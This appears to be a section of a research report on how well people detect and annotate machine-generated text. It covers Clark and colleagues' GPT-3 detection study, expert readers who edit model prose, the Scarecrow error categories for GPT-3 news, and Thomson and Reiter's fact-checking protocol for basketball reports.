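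### Five short texts per reader

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested how accurate such guesses are. They recruited 780 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and paid each $1.25 to judge five passages, some written by people and the rest by a model. Each worker saw only one type of text (stories, local news or recipes) and output from only one model (GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3), which made six groups of 130.

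The human-written stories came from Reddit and all began "Once upon a time", and the prompt for the models ended with the same phrase. For news, the prompt gave a real headline and first sentence, and for recipes, a title and a list of ingredients. Every prompt also included three human-written examples. The researchers cut each passage at the end of a sentence soon after its hundredth word, so readers didn't have to follow a long plot or argument.

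Readers chose between "definitely" and "possibly" human-written, and "possibly" and "definitely" machine-generated. The researchers then merged the four answers into two. This is how often readers were right, including those in a second experiment who had some training first:

| Model | Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 62% | 57% | 55% | 58% |
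| GPT-3 | None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3 | Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-3 | Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-3 | Comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Without training, readers were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. In the GPT-3 groups, they called about two-thirds of all passages human and recognised only about 36% of GPT-3's passages as machine-written. Since half the passages were human-written, these figures imply that readers also called about 36% of the human passages machine-written, so their "machine" answers gave no evidence of who had written a passage.

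The readers also agreed with each other only about as often as chance would predict, with alphas between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3. A third of the answers were "machine", so the alphas aren't low because that label was rare. The readers suspected different passages, yet about half their answers were "definitely" human or machine.

### The reasons readers gave

Readers also had to comment on their answers. Clark and colleagues labelled the reasons in 150 of these comments from the GPT-3 groups. Form, such as grammar, spelling and style, made up 47% of the labels, and content, such as factual accuracy and consistency, made up 25%. The other 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. Only readers who answered "definitely human-written" had to say why. Everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human, which may have led them to mention form more often because details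 like punctuation are easy to change.

Readers' reasons for their guesses often contradicted each other. They cited formality, clarity and spelling mistakes as evidence both for a human writer and for a machine. One reader thought no bot could manage such good grammar and punctuation, while another noticed a missing Oxford comma and wrote, "A computer would know better." Someone else ruled out a machine because the text mentioned love. Another reader decided that a person had written a news article because it quoted somebody, reasoning that AI cannot interview people.

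In a pilot study with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in language processing, the most accurate readers looked at things like repetition and paid less attention to style. The students mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense more than the crowdworkers did. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar result, in which common-sense errors and irrelevant content were more reliable signs of machine writing than bad grammar.

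### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues then tried to teach 1,170 new workers what to look for in the GPT-3 passages. One group read instructions to watch for repetition and false or contradictory statements, and to be wary of judging by grammar or style. Another group had three practice rounds, each followed by the right answer and a short explanation. A third group saw the practice passages in pairs, one written by a person and one by a machine, and had to pick the machine's.

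The practice rounds worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. They were the only training with a significant effect overall, though the effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The practice rounds also changed what readers looked at. In a new sample of comments, the share of labels about content doubled to 50%, while the share about form fell to 32.5%.

Accuracy improved almost entirely because readers suspected machines more often. After the practice rounds, they recognised about half of GPT-3's passages, up from 36%, while the share of human passages they wrongly suspected rose from about 36% to 39%. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, so confidence rose much more than accuracy.

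### Why wrong guesses do not show equal quality

One recipe in the study told cooks to bake something "in the preheated oven for 20 minutes on top of the stove". If a machine wrote this, three readers could still all answer "human" for different reasons. A hurried reader might see ingredients, an oven and a cooking time, and look no further. A more careful reader might check the spelling and punctuation and find nothing wrong. A third might notice the stove but blame a careless cook, believing that machines write broken English. The researcher would then have three votes for a human author, even though nobody could follow the recipe.

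Accuracy can also be 50% when every reader notices a mistake, if half take it as the sign of a machine and half as the sign of a tired person. Clark and colleagues found readers arguing in both directions, so some of this probably happened, but their data can't separate its effect from that of haste or inattention.

In a study of poetry, readers correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a poem only 46.6% of the time, yet they rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). This casts doubt on an assumption in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's test of rating methods, that people will have no preference between stories they can't tell apart.

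The significance of passing as human also depends on which human writing the model has to match. The Reddit stories had not been selected for quality, and Clark and colleagues call them the noisiest of their human texts. Passing for an unedited Reddit post is a much weaker achievement than passing for a published short story.

### Learning from feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. For each pair, GPT-4o was given the first 500 words of a real text and continued it in the same style. Readers saw part of its continuation next to part of the real one and had to pick the human passage. One machine-written passage is about an unhappy conductor, but halfway through it introduces a mycologist who begins sentence after sentence with "I love".

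Readers who learned their results only at the end were right 55.4% of the time. Those who saw the right answer after every pair averaged 65.1%, although nobody told them which clues to use. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, so they were better by the end than the average suggests.

Among readers who received no feedback, the most confident were the least accurate, with less than half their answers right at the highest level of confidence. A few people were repeatedly wrong. Someone who is consistently wrong can tell the texts apart but mistakes the human one for the machine's. Many readers seem to have assumed that the human text would be easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times higher when the reader had found the human passage easier.

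### Readers who edit machine text for a living

The best human results come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. The articles came in five batches of 60, each half machine-written. GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote articles and then paraphrased them. OpenAI's o1-Pro, a model trained to reason before answering, wrote those in the last two. For the final batch, it also received a guide to the clues the readers used, with instructions to avoid them.

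Readers labelled each article, rated their confidence, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph of explanation. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing judged only the first batch, while the five experts judged all 300 articles.

| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts, on average | 57% | 52% |
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% |
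| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% |
| Majority of the five experts | 99% | 0% |

The majority vote of five experts was wrong about one of the 300 articles, which o1-Pro had written. Individual experts were wrong about 4% to 21% of the articles. Voting greatly reduces errors when readers make different mistakes. If five people each misjudge 9% of articles, roughly the average here, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about less than 1%. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and missed every machine-written article in the last batch, but the other four experts' votes made up for it.

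Careful reading is not enough to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Like the experts, the non-experts had to highlight clues and write explanations, but they did little better than chance, with an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5. They took fancy words and neutral prose as signs of machine writing. They also thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatical sentences, while the experts knew that machines were more likely to.

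However, the paper's title claims more than the study can support. Russell and colleagues started with one reader who had done very well, then recruited ten others who edited or wrote professionally and often used language models. Five of the ten failed a screening test of five hard articles, and a sixth fell short on the rest of the first batch. The experts had therefore already proved good at the task and were not typical heavy users of ChatGPT. The selection can't explain their success on the other 240 articles, because those articles weren't used to choose them.

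In their Czech study, Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they guessed. This need not contradict Russell and colleagues, because the Czech study asked about any use of AI. One of Russell's non-experts also used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Editing a model's prose every week gives a person much more practice at noticing its patterns than asking it questions does. Russell's experts also judged whole articles instead of 100-word texts.

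Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to be enough to reliably tell machine-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of human detection studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's mental-health advice from an expert's.

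### A recognisable style is not a defect

The experts' success doesn't show that the machine articles were bad. These are the clues they mentioned most often, as a share of all their explanations:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts noticed in machine articles |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Lists of exactly three items, "not only … but also" |
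| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
| Quotes | 22% | Every speaker sounds like the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

Some of these clues are faults by any standard. Quotes that all sound alike make a news article worse, particularly if the model invented them. But faultless grammar, which would earn a high score for fluency, counted here as evidence of a machine. One expert noticed that certain names recurred, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. The names are an excellent clue, but they don't make any single article worse. A model's favourite word may be harmless in one article and tiresome by the hundredth, but a reader who judges one text at a time can't report that.

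The same clues can lead readers to mistake a person's writing for a machine's. Experts cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly suspecting a human-written article, usually because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Scoring texts by how human they seem would lower the score of that journalist's article and raise the score of a machine-written text with a few typing errors added.

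In *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI* (October 2026), Agrahari, Kumar and Singh had four native speakers, all with training in linguistics or computer science, judge 800 Hindi texts. To judge origin, they were instructed to label a text "human-like" if it seemed natural and "LLM-like" if it seemed formulaic. A formulaic text by a person therefore fits the "LLM-like" label, so the answers mix a guess about authorship with a judgment of style.

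The four readers agreed more on how fluent a text was (Fleiss' kappa 0.72) than on whether a person or a machine wrote it (0.54). Agrahari and colleagues do not report how often the guesses were right. Agreement on origin was still far higher than Clark and colleagues found, but text length may explain much of it. In the full collection, human texts average 29 words, while the averages for different models range from 115 to 773, so the readers could have agreed by labelling every very short text as human.

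The Fleiss' kappa figure is also doubtful, because Krippendorff's alpha for the same judgments was 0.67. The two should be almost identical when four people all answer the same two-choice question about 800 texts, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

Whether a text is true can also affect guesses about its author. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, readers recognised 58.6% of false machine-written texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. If people expect machines to get things wrong, an accurate model will seem more human for reasons unrelated to how it writes.

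### Tests from 2026

Most recent studies still find that ordinary readers' guesses are close to chance, though several of these studies used old models. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine texts. The newest of its six models was GPT-4o, from 2024. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, because it gives a minimum of five judgments per person but its totals average about two.

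*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them. Researchers who want to know which text people prefer therefore have to hide who wrote it, as some of the later comparisons with professional writers do.

Language models have become much better at this task than most people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and a simple question about who wrote it. On more than 36,000 documents, including news, fiction and student essays, three leading models correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote the prose 94–95% of the time. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, misclassified only one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. In a smaller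 test, GPT-4o from 2024 had been right 55% of the time.

These texts are of the same kinds as the ones readers failed on, though not the same texts. Ordinary readers who guess at chance level are probably missing or misreading differences that exist. It is less clear how well experienced readers would do now, because the newest model whose text Russell's experts judged was o1-Pro, from late 2024.

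Clark and colleagues concluded from their results that researchers who must use brief crowdsourced evaluations should train readers with examples and ask them for their reasons. But they preferred tasks that give readers a motive to attend to content, such as judging whether a piece of advice would help someone. Other researchers responded by having readers mark specific errors in a text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

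## Crowdworkers marking errors with the ten Scarecrow categories

Readers in Clark and colleagues' study could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) set out to show that crowdworkers with some training and a more specific task could still find fault with GPT-3's writing. The workers marked each stretch of text that seemed wrong and said what was wrong with it, rather than guessing who wrote the text. With this scheme, called Scarecrow, the researchers collected over 41,000 marked spans on about 1,300 paragraphs.

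All the paragraphs are news. For each one, the researchers took the first sentence of a real article from January 2020 as a prompt and had a language model continue it for 80 to 145 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). The human baseline was the sentences that followed in the real article. The annotators knew that a person had written the prompt but not who had written the rest. The researchers chose January 2020 because GPT-3 might have seen earlier articles in training, and from February the news was full of a pandemic that was absent from the model's training data.

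### Ten categories in three groups

The researchers drafted a list of error types from linguistic analysis and faults they had seen in real outputs. They then revised it in pilot studies, in which 30 crowdworkers made 750 annotations. They wanted types that ordinary people could learn in an hour or two.

| Group | Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "the positive emoticons in cats" |
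| | Off-Prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it | The prompt reports record growth in China, and the text says the economy shrank |
| | Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | "got rid of clutter and clutter-filled spaces" |
| | Self-Contradiction | Text that contradicts itself | A shopping mall will furlough staff but has no plans to cut their hours |
| | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other type | A man draws a map of cheese toast on a piece of toast |
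| Factual errors | Bad Math | Wrong sums or conversions | "£1,000 ($18,868)" |
| | Encyclopedic | Claims the annotator knows to be false | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan |
| | Commonsense | Violations of everyday knowledge | Nearly 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | Claims a reader would have to look up | A named doctor runs a named foundation |
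| | Technical Jargon | Words that need expertise | "photovoltaic" |

The language errors go well beyond fluency. Off-Prompt is close to what this report calls relevance, and a self-contradicting paragraph can be perfectly fluent.

The factual error marks only partly measure a text's accuracy, because the researchers told annotators not to look up claims they marked as Needs Google. The false answer that Scott reached the South Pole first would get an Encyclopedic mark from an annotator who knows the history. One who doesn't might mark it as Needs Google, and could just as reasonably mark the true version the same way. Reader issues such as Needs Google are therefore not errors, and the researchers leave them out of a text's error total.

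### One annotation, step by step

One training example is about a PhD student who claims to have found "a clever way to explain the positive emoticons in cats". The annotator first highlights the smallest span that contains the problem, here the word "emoticons". The researchers asked for small spans because they can later widen a mark to the phrase or sentence, but they can't narrow one.

The annotator then picks exactly one error type for the span. "Emoticons" was probably meant to be "emotions", so the type is Grammar and Usage. Next, the annotator rates the error's severity. A 1 means it has almost no effect on quality, a 2 means the text is understandable but clearly has a problem, and a 3 means the error almost ruins the text. "Emoticons" gets a 2, since readers can guess the meaning. Last, the annotator explains the problem in their own words.

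If a span repeats or contradicts an earlier passage, the annotator also highlights that passage. If a span has two problems, the annotator marks it once for each.

The explanation is useful because the error type is sometimes debatable. An annotator who took "emoticons" literally might reasonably call it a Commonsense error, since cats don't have any. The two marks would then count as a disagreement, although both annotators had noticed the same odd word.

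### A $40 test and ten annotators per paragraph

The researchers paid each Mechanical Turk worker $40 to take a qualification task that combined training with a test. It had ten exercises in marking spans (5 points each), ten multiple-choice questions about error types (3 points each) and one full paragraph to annotate (20 points). The model solution for the paragraph listed seven errors, and a worker who found five of them got full marks. Workers needed 90 of the 100 points to pass.

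Workers who passed the tests earned $3.50 for each paragraph they annotated, and the median annotation took 212 seconds. Ten workers annotated each paragraph, so one paragraph cost $35. By comparison, Karpinska and colleagues paid 60 cents for three ratings of a story. Pay for all 13,056 Scarecrow annotations must have come to about $46,000, not counting the tests.

Scarecrow used ten annotators because most of the problems that workers marked in its pilot studies were real, but each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any given error. If that chance is 30%, one worker will miss the error 70% of the time, but ten working independently will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the chance is 10%, all ten will still miss it about 35% of the time.

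In the main data, workers' marks overlapped much more for some error types than for others. Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. For Off-Prompt, 88% of the words a worker marked were also marked by at least one of the others, but the worker marked only 31% of the words the others had marked. For Commonsense, the figures were 17% and 2%.

The comparison can't show how many real errors a worker missed, because the other nine people's marks may be wrong. A careful worker who doesn't mark the others' false alarms appears to have missed errors.

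### Agreement on rare errors

The researchers measured agreement word by word, separately for each type of error. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, and a simpler figure, the share of words marked by at least one annotator that a second annotator marked with the same type.

| Category | Alpha | Marked words that a second annotator confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Math | 0.99 | 30% |
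| Encyclopedic | 0.98 | 12% |
| Commonsense | 0.88 | 20% |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 38% |
| Self-Contradiction | 0.87 | 26% |
| Incoherent | 0.73 | 49% |
| Grammar and Usage | 0.72 | 30% |
| Off-Prompt | 0.71 | 61% |

The two columns nearly contradict each other. Off-Prompt has the lowest alpha but the most confirmed marks. Encyclopedic has an almost perfect alpha, yet for 88% of the marked words, none of the nine other annotators confirmed the mark.

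Dou and colleagues warn that alpha may be deceptively high for rare errors such as Bad Math, because annotators leave 99% of words unmarked for it. That can't be the whole explanation, because alpha corrects for chance, and this correction normally lowers a coefficient when one label is rare, as in the kappa example with 100 sentences.

The likely cause is how the researchers averaged. To save computing time, they calculated alpha for each paragraph and then took the mean. If one of ten annotators marks three words of a 100-word paragraph as Bad Math and the others mark nothing, alpha for that paragraph is correctly about zero. But if nobody marks any Bad Math, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. If a program counts such paragraphs as perfect agreement, nine of them and one paragraph with a lone mark will average 0.90, even though no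 two annotators marked the same words.

The paper doesn't explain how it treated these empty cases, and even their treatment may not account for a figure as high as 0.98. In GPT-3's paragraphs, annotators made about one Encyclopedic mark for every four paragraphs and seldom agreed on them. The second column is the safer guide to whether annotators found the same errors. By that measure, Off-Prompt, Incoherent and Redundant marks are more reliable than marks for false facts.

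The alpha of 0.72 for Grammar and Usage excludes small errors (severity 1), which the researchers dropped from all their analyses. With those errors included, alpha would have been 0.56.

### Counting errors or covered words

To compare systems, the researchers mainly used span coverage, the average share of a text's words that annotators mark with a given error type. An annotator who marks nothing counts as zero. If three of the ten annotators mark the same 20 words in a 100-word paragraph, and the rest mark nothing, the coverage is 6%. Coverage therefore depends on both how many annotators notice an error and how long the error is. It could exceed 100%, because annotators can mark the same words for several errors.

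A simple count of spans can put systems in a different order. Suppose two systems each write 100 words, and all the annotators agree on the errors:

| System | What annotators mark | Spans | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five wrong words in five different places | 5 | 5% |
| B | One 20-word sentence about dentists in an article about dogs | 1 | 20% |

System A has more errors, but system B has more faulty text. Which measure is better depends on the kind of error. Coverage makes sense for digressions, which waste more of the reader's time the longer they go on. It makes less sense for factual errors, since a single wrong name can do more harm than 20 irrelevant words.

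In the real data, counting spans instead of covered words changed the order of the models for Redundant, Self-Contradiction and Technical Jargon. GPT-3 repeated itself in about as many places as the smaller models but at greater length. A typical repetition by the smallest model was "starting to start", while GPT-3 would rephrase one idea about productivity for several sentences. Weighting each span by its severity did not change the order of the models.

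### Which errors became rarer in larger models

The study compared four models. GPT-2 Small had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), GPT-2 XL had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Grover was the same size as GPT-2 XL but had trained on news.

Encyclopedic, Commonsense and Incoherent errors fell with training on news and again with GPT-3's greater size. Off-Prompt, Bad Math, and Grammar and Usage errors stopped falling before GPT-3, although Grammar and Usage errors show a clearer decline when measured by the number of spans.

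Self-Contradiction and Redundant errors were more common in some of the larger models' text and less common in human text. GPT-2 Small's text contained fewer self-contradictions than most other models' did. Dou and colleagues attribute this to its incoherence, because it contained so few clear claims that there was little to contradict. A model can therefore make more errors of one type because it makes fewer of another.

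The paper's abstract says that larger models had improved at common sense but not at mathematics. The finding about mathematics rests on very few marks. Sets of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, with ten annotators per paragraph, had on average about nine Bad Math marks, compared with 39 for Commonsense and 483 for Needs Google. When the researchers repeatedly drew such sets at random, the number of Bad Math marks had a standard deviation of 44% of the average. News paragraphs also seldom require arithmetic, so they are a poor test of it. These models are long out of date, and AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

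Human text had the most reader issues, probably because journalists name more people, dates and figures. Across all ten categories, each annotator in the main comparison made an average of 2.9 marks per human paragraph and 3.0 per GPT-3 paragraph. A researcher who counted only the total would have concluded that the two wrote about equally well.

### How the sampling settings changed the results

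A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate procedure then picks one. Three settings control this choice. Temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours likely words, and at zero it always takes the likeliest. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to p. The frequency penalty discourages repetition by lowering a word's score each time the word appears:

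new score = model's score − (number of earlier uses × penalty)

For the main comparison, all the models used a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.96 and no penalty. The researchers then tested GPT-3 with fourteen combinations of settings. This is how much of its text annotators marked as faulty at different temperatures, with top-p fixed at 0.96:

| Temperature | Coverage without penalty | Coverage with full penalty |
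|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 37% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |

GPT-3's results varied by a factor of four depending on the settings. At temperature zero without a penalty on repetition, it did worse than GPT-2 XL, which has less than a hundredth of its parameters. Most of the problem was repetition, with Redundant marks covering 29% of the text at temperature zero but only 2% at temperature 1. Off-Prompt marks rose from 5% to 10% over the same range, because choosing unlikely words more often makes the text more likely to change subject. When the penalty limited repetition, the lowest temperature gave the best results.

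Sampling settings are therefore a confound whenever researchers compare models. If one team samples its model with a penalty and another team does not, the difference in errors may have little to do with the models. Using the same settings for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, since a setting that suits one model may handicap another. Dou and colleagues varied the settings only for GPT-3, so their results don't show how much GPT-2 XL would have improved with better ones.

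### False alarms in human news

At its best setting, with temperature zero and a full penalty, GPT-3 seemed to match the human journalists. Annotators marked about as much error in its text as in theirs. The mix of errors was similar, though GPT-3's text had somewhat more repetition and the human text somewhat more grammar errors.

One of the researchers then checked whether the marks were right. For each of the eight types of error, the researcher picked ten marks at random from GPT-3's text and ten from human text, 160 in all, and read each passage carefully.

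Annotators marked some real faults in human articles that the journalists had not made. The articles came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of text copied automatically from the web, and links or advertisements sometimes interrupted a sentence. Annotators readily marked these interruptions, and the researchers excluded them, along with a few similar cases in GPT-3's text, such as a stray "Which?" that the model seems to have picked up from editors' tags on Wikipedia.

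After weighting the results by how common each type of error was, they estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, but only 9% of those on human text. If annotators had made 100 marks on each, GPT-3's text would have 48 real errors and the journalists' text would have nine, a ratio of more than five to one.

Ten marks per type is a small sample, so the exact ratio is uncertain. If one of the ten is legitimate, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. Still, the difference between 48% and 9% is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. One member of the team that designed the scheme gave all the verdicts, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide which texts were human. The check also covers only errors that someone had marked, so it can't show how many errors all ten annotators missed in either kind of text.

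These figures are hard to reconcile with the pilot studies, which found that most marks were real problems. The pilots may have used text with more obvious errors. Even a hasty annotator will usually mark a real mistake in a paragraph full of them, but if a paragraph has hardly any, most of the marks will be false alarms, even if annotators rarely make them.

Human news seems to attract more false alarms than GPT-3's text, so researchers can't correct for them by subtracting the same number from every text. In the example with 100 marks each, 91 of the marks on human text are false, against 52 on GPT-3's. This may be partly because real articles often jump to background that has no obvious link to the first sentence. Annotators marked Off-Prompt more than any other error in human text, and Dou and colleagues suspect that many of those marks were wrong.

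The task may also have encouraged annotators to find fault, because they spent an hour or more learning to spot errors and then searched paragraph after paragraph for them. The *Scarecrow* project page describes Off-Prompt and Self-Contradiction errors as things that "the AI" writes. If the training used the same words, annotators had reason to expect a machine's mistakes even in a journalist's paragraph.

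A human baseline is still worth having, because the researchers would not have discovered the problem without it. But readers shouldn't treat its raw error count as the number of mistakes journalists make. Studies of good text need a second stage in which someone checks a sample of the marks, ideally without knowing who wrote each passage.

### Text longer than a paragraph

The researchers kept the texts to one paragraph of at most 145 tokens because longer ones are harder for crowdworkers and introduce new kinds of error. As a result, annotators couldn't find a character whose age changes between chapters, or an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its opening. They also couldn't judge whether an article spends too long on a side issue or repeats the same point on every page.

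The ten categories would miss some weaknesses of current models in text of any length. *Scarecrow* has no category for text that is correct and on topic but empty, although Dou and colleagues suggested adding a "Generic" label. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) derived its own list of categories from the edits that eight professional writers made to model prose. The list includes purple prose and unnecessary exposition, such as spelling out what the reader has already gathered. An annotator using *Scarecrow* would have no category for most of these faults, since Redundant covers only repetition.

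A more recent scheme applies span marking to whole articles. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and language-processing researchers, what makes a text "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine writing. They grouped the answers into seven codes: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Density covers wordy passages that convey little, and coherence includes how well paragraphs work together.

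Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then marked news articles that averaged 871 words, about six times *Scarecrow*'s upper limit on length. The articles came from Russell and colleagues' study of expert readers. Journalists wrote some of them, and GPT-4o, Claude and o1-Pro wrote the others. The editors earned $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes per article, so each reading cost roughly $6 to $11, far less per word than *Scarecrow*'s annotations cost.

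The editors often marked the same places. Between 64% and 80% of the spans overlapped, depending on the pair of editors. This measure isn't corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap more easily. The editors agreed much less about what was wrong, with kappa between 0.01 and 0.18 for individual codes.

The editors also disagreed on whether a text was slop overall. Across the news articles and a set of short answers to search questions, kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues say these values look low partly because slop was uncommon, but the editors labelled 36% of texts as slop on average. Agreement was higher on the news articles alone, which the researchers describe as fair to moderate.

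The marked spans were more informative than the disagreement suggests. The more spans editors marked in a news article, the more likely they were to call it slop (correlation 0.70). In news, that judgment was linked to problems including weak relevance, low density and poor tone. In the short answers, it depended mostly on factual errors and structure.

Other recent studies find that people agree more on where an error is than on its type. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in summaries, and their agreement had an F1 score of 0.28 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of each person's marks that the other matched. When the type also had to match, the score fell to between 0.11 and 0.20.

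Errors are even harder to mark in better text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap between human annotators of at most 0.51 on the same scale. In near-perfect translations several paragraphs long, annotators often disagreed on whether a small imperfection was an error at all. *Scarecrow*'s annotators had the same trouble with human-written news in 2021, and researchers can now expect it with text from the best models.

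Replacing the annotators with a language model had not solved this by 2025. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the guide that their editors had used, and its verdicts on slop agreed with the editors' about as often as chance would predict (kappa = 0.01). Results were more encouraging in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). Across three marking tasks, models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less. Both studies used models that are now at least a generation old.

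## Annotators marking factual mistakes in reports written from data

*Scarecrow*'s annotators did not look up the claims they were unsure about. Claims in basketball reports are much easier to check, because statistics websites record nearly everything that happens in a professional game. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, used these records to design a stricter kind of span marking, in which annotators check each claim in a report against the records and mark only mistakes of fact.

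Three research systems from 2017 to 2020 wrote the reports, which averaged 289 words. These data-to-text systems turn data into prose, and their main input was a box score, a table of each player's points, rebounds and other statistics. They are far weaker than today's language models, so their error rates are out of date, but researchers still build on the annotation procedure.

### Six kinds of mistake

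Annotators give each mistake one of six labels. The first five examples below come from a sample report, pieced together from real outputs, about the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns.

| Label | What it covers | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | People, teams, places and days of the week | "Monday" | The game was on a Wednesday |
| Number | Figures in digits or words | "59" points in the first half | The Grizzlies scored 46 |
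| Word | Any other wrong word | "out-scored" the Suns in the first half | The Suns were ahead |
| Context | A phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", just after a sentence about a Grizzlies player | Thomas did score 15, but for the Suns |
| Not checkable | Claims that annotators can't check, or not in reasonable time | "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Someone would have to add up every earlier game |
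| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | "run with the first - round win of the season" | It has no clear meaning |

The labels are simple because annotators in the pilot studies struggled with more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression". As a result, some labels cover quite different faults, which a developer would fix in different ways. Thomson and Reiter (2021) point out in a follow-up in *Generation Challenges* that a Number error can be a figure copied wrongly from the table or one calculated wrongly, such as a half-time score added up from two quarters.

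### How annotators check a claim and settle disputes

Each annotator receives the report as a Word document, with links to the game's records. To check the claim that Marc Gasol "scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies", the annotator looks up the players' points. Gasol did score 18, but his team-mate Mike Conley scored 24, so "leading" is a Word error. The annotator marks the word, then adds the label and a correction in a list below the report. Checking claims about a team's recent form can require the records of earlier games, but the instructions limit the search to the last few.

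Annotators don't mark a true claim as a mistake, even if the system had no data to support it. For example, they mark nothing if a system with no information about the Suns' next opponent guesses correctly. In the terms used earlier, the protocol measures factuality and not faithfulness, although in practice the annotators mostly trust one website. Thomson and Reiter think factuality is closer to what readers want. The protocol also lets a system make sensible inferences, such as that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis. But a developer can't tell a lucky guess from a fact in the system's data.

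Good annotators were hard to find. Eighteen Mechanical Turk workers took a qualifying task that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed went on to do the work, all of them men who regularly watched or played basketball.

The three annotators worked separately on every report, and a researcher then combined their marks. An error went on the final list if at least two of the three had marked it. The researcher ignored small differences in the marked words, such as "Boston Celtics" versus "the Boston Celtics". If an annotator had broken a written rule, for example by labelling a wrong day as a Word error, the researcher applied the rule. The majority decided the remaining disagreements.

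### Errors, agreement and cost

The final list for 21 reports had 418 errors, or about 20 per report. There were 184 Number errors, 105 Name errors, 80 Word errors, 19 Context errors, 6 uncheckable claims and 3 others. For the remaining 21 errors, no two annotators chose the same category. In the larger set of reports from 2021, Name errors were much more common in the last sentence, which usually announced the next game. The systems had no data about that game, so the opponent and day they gave were guesses.

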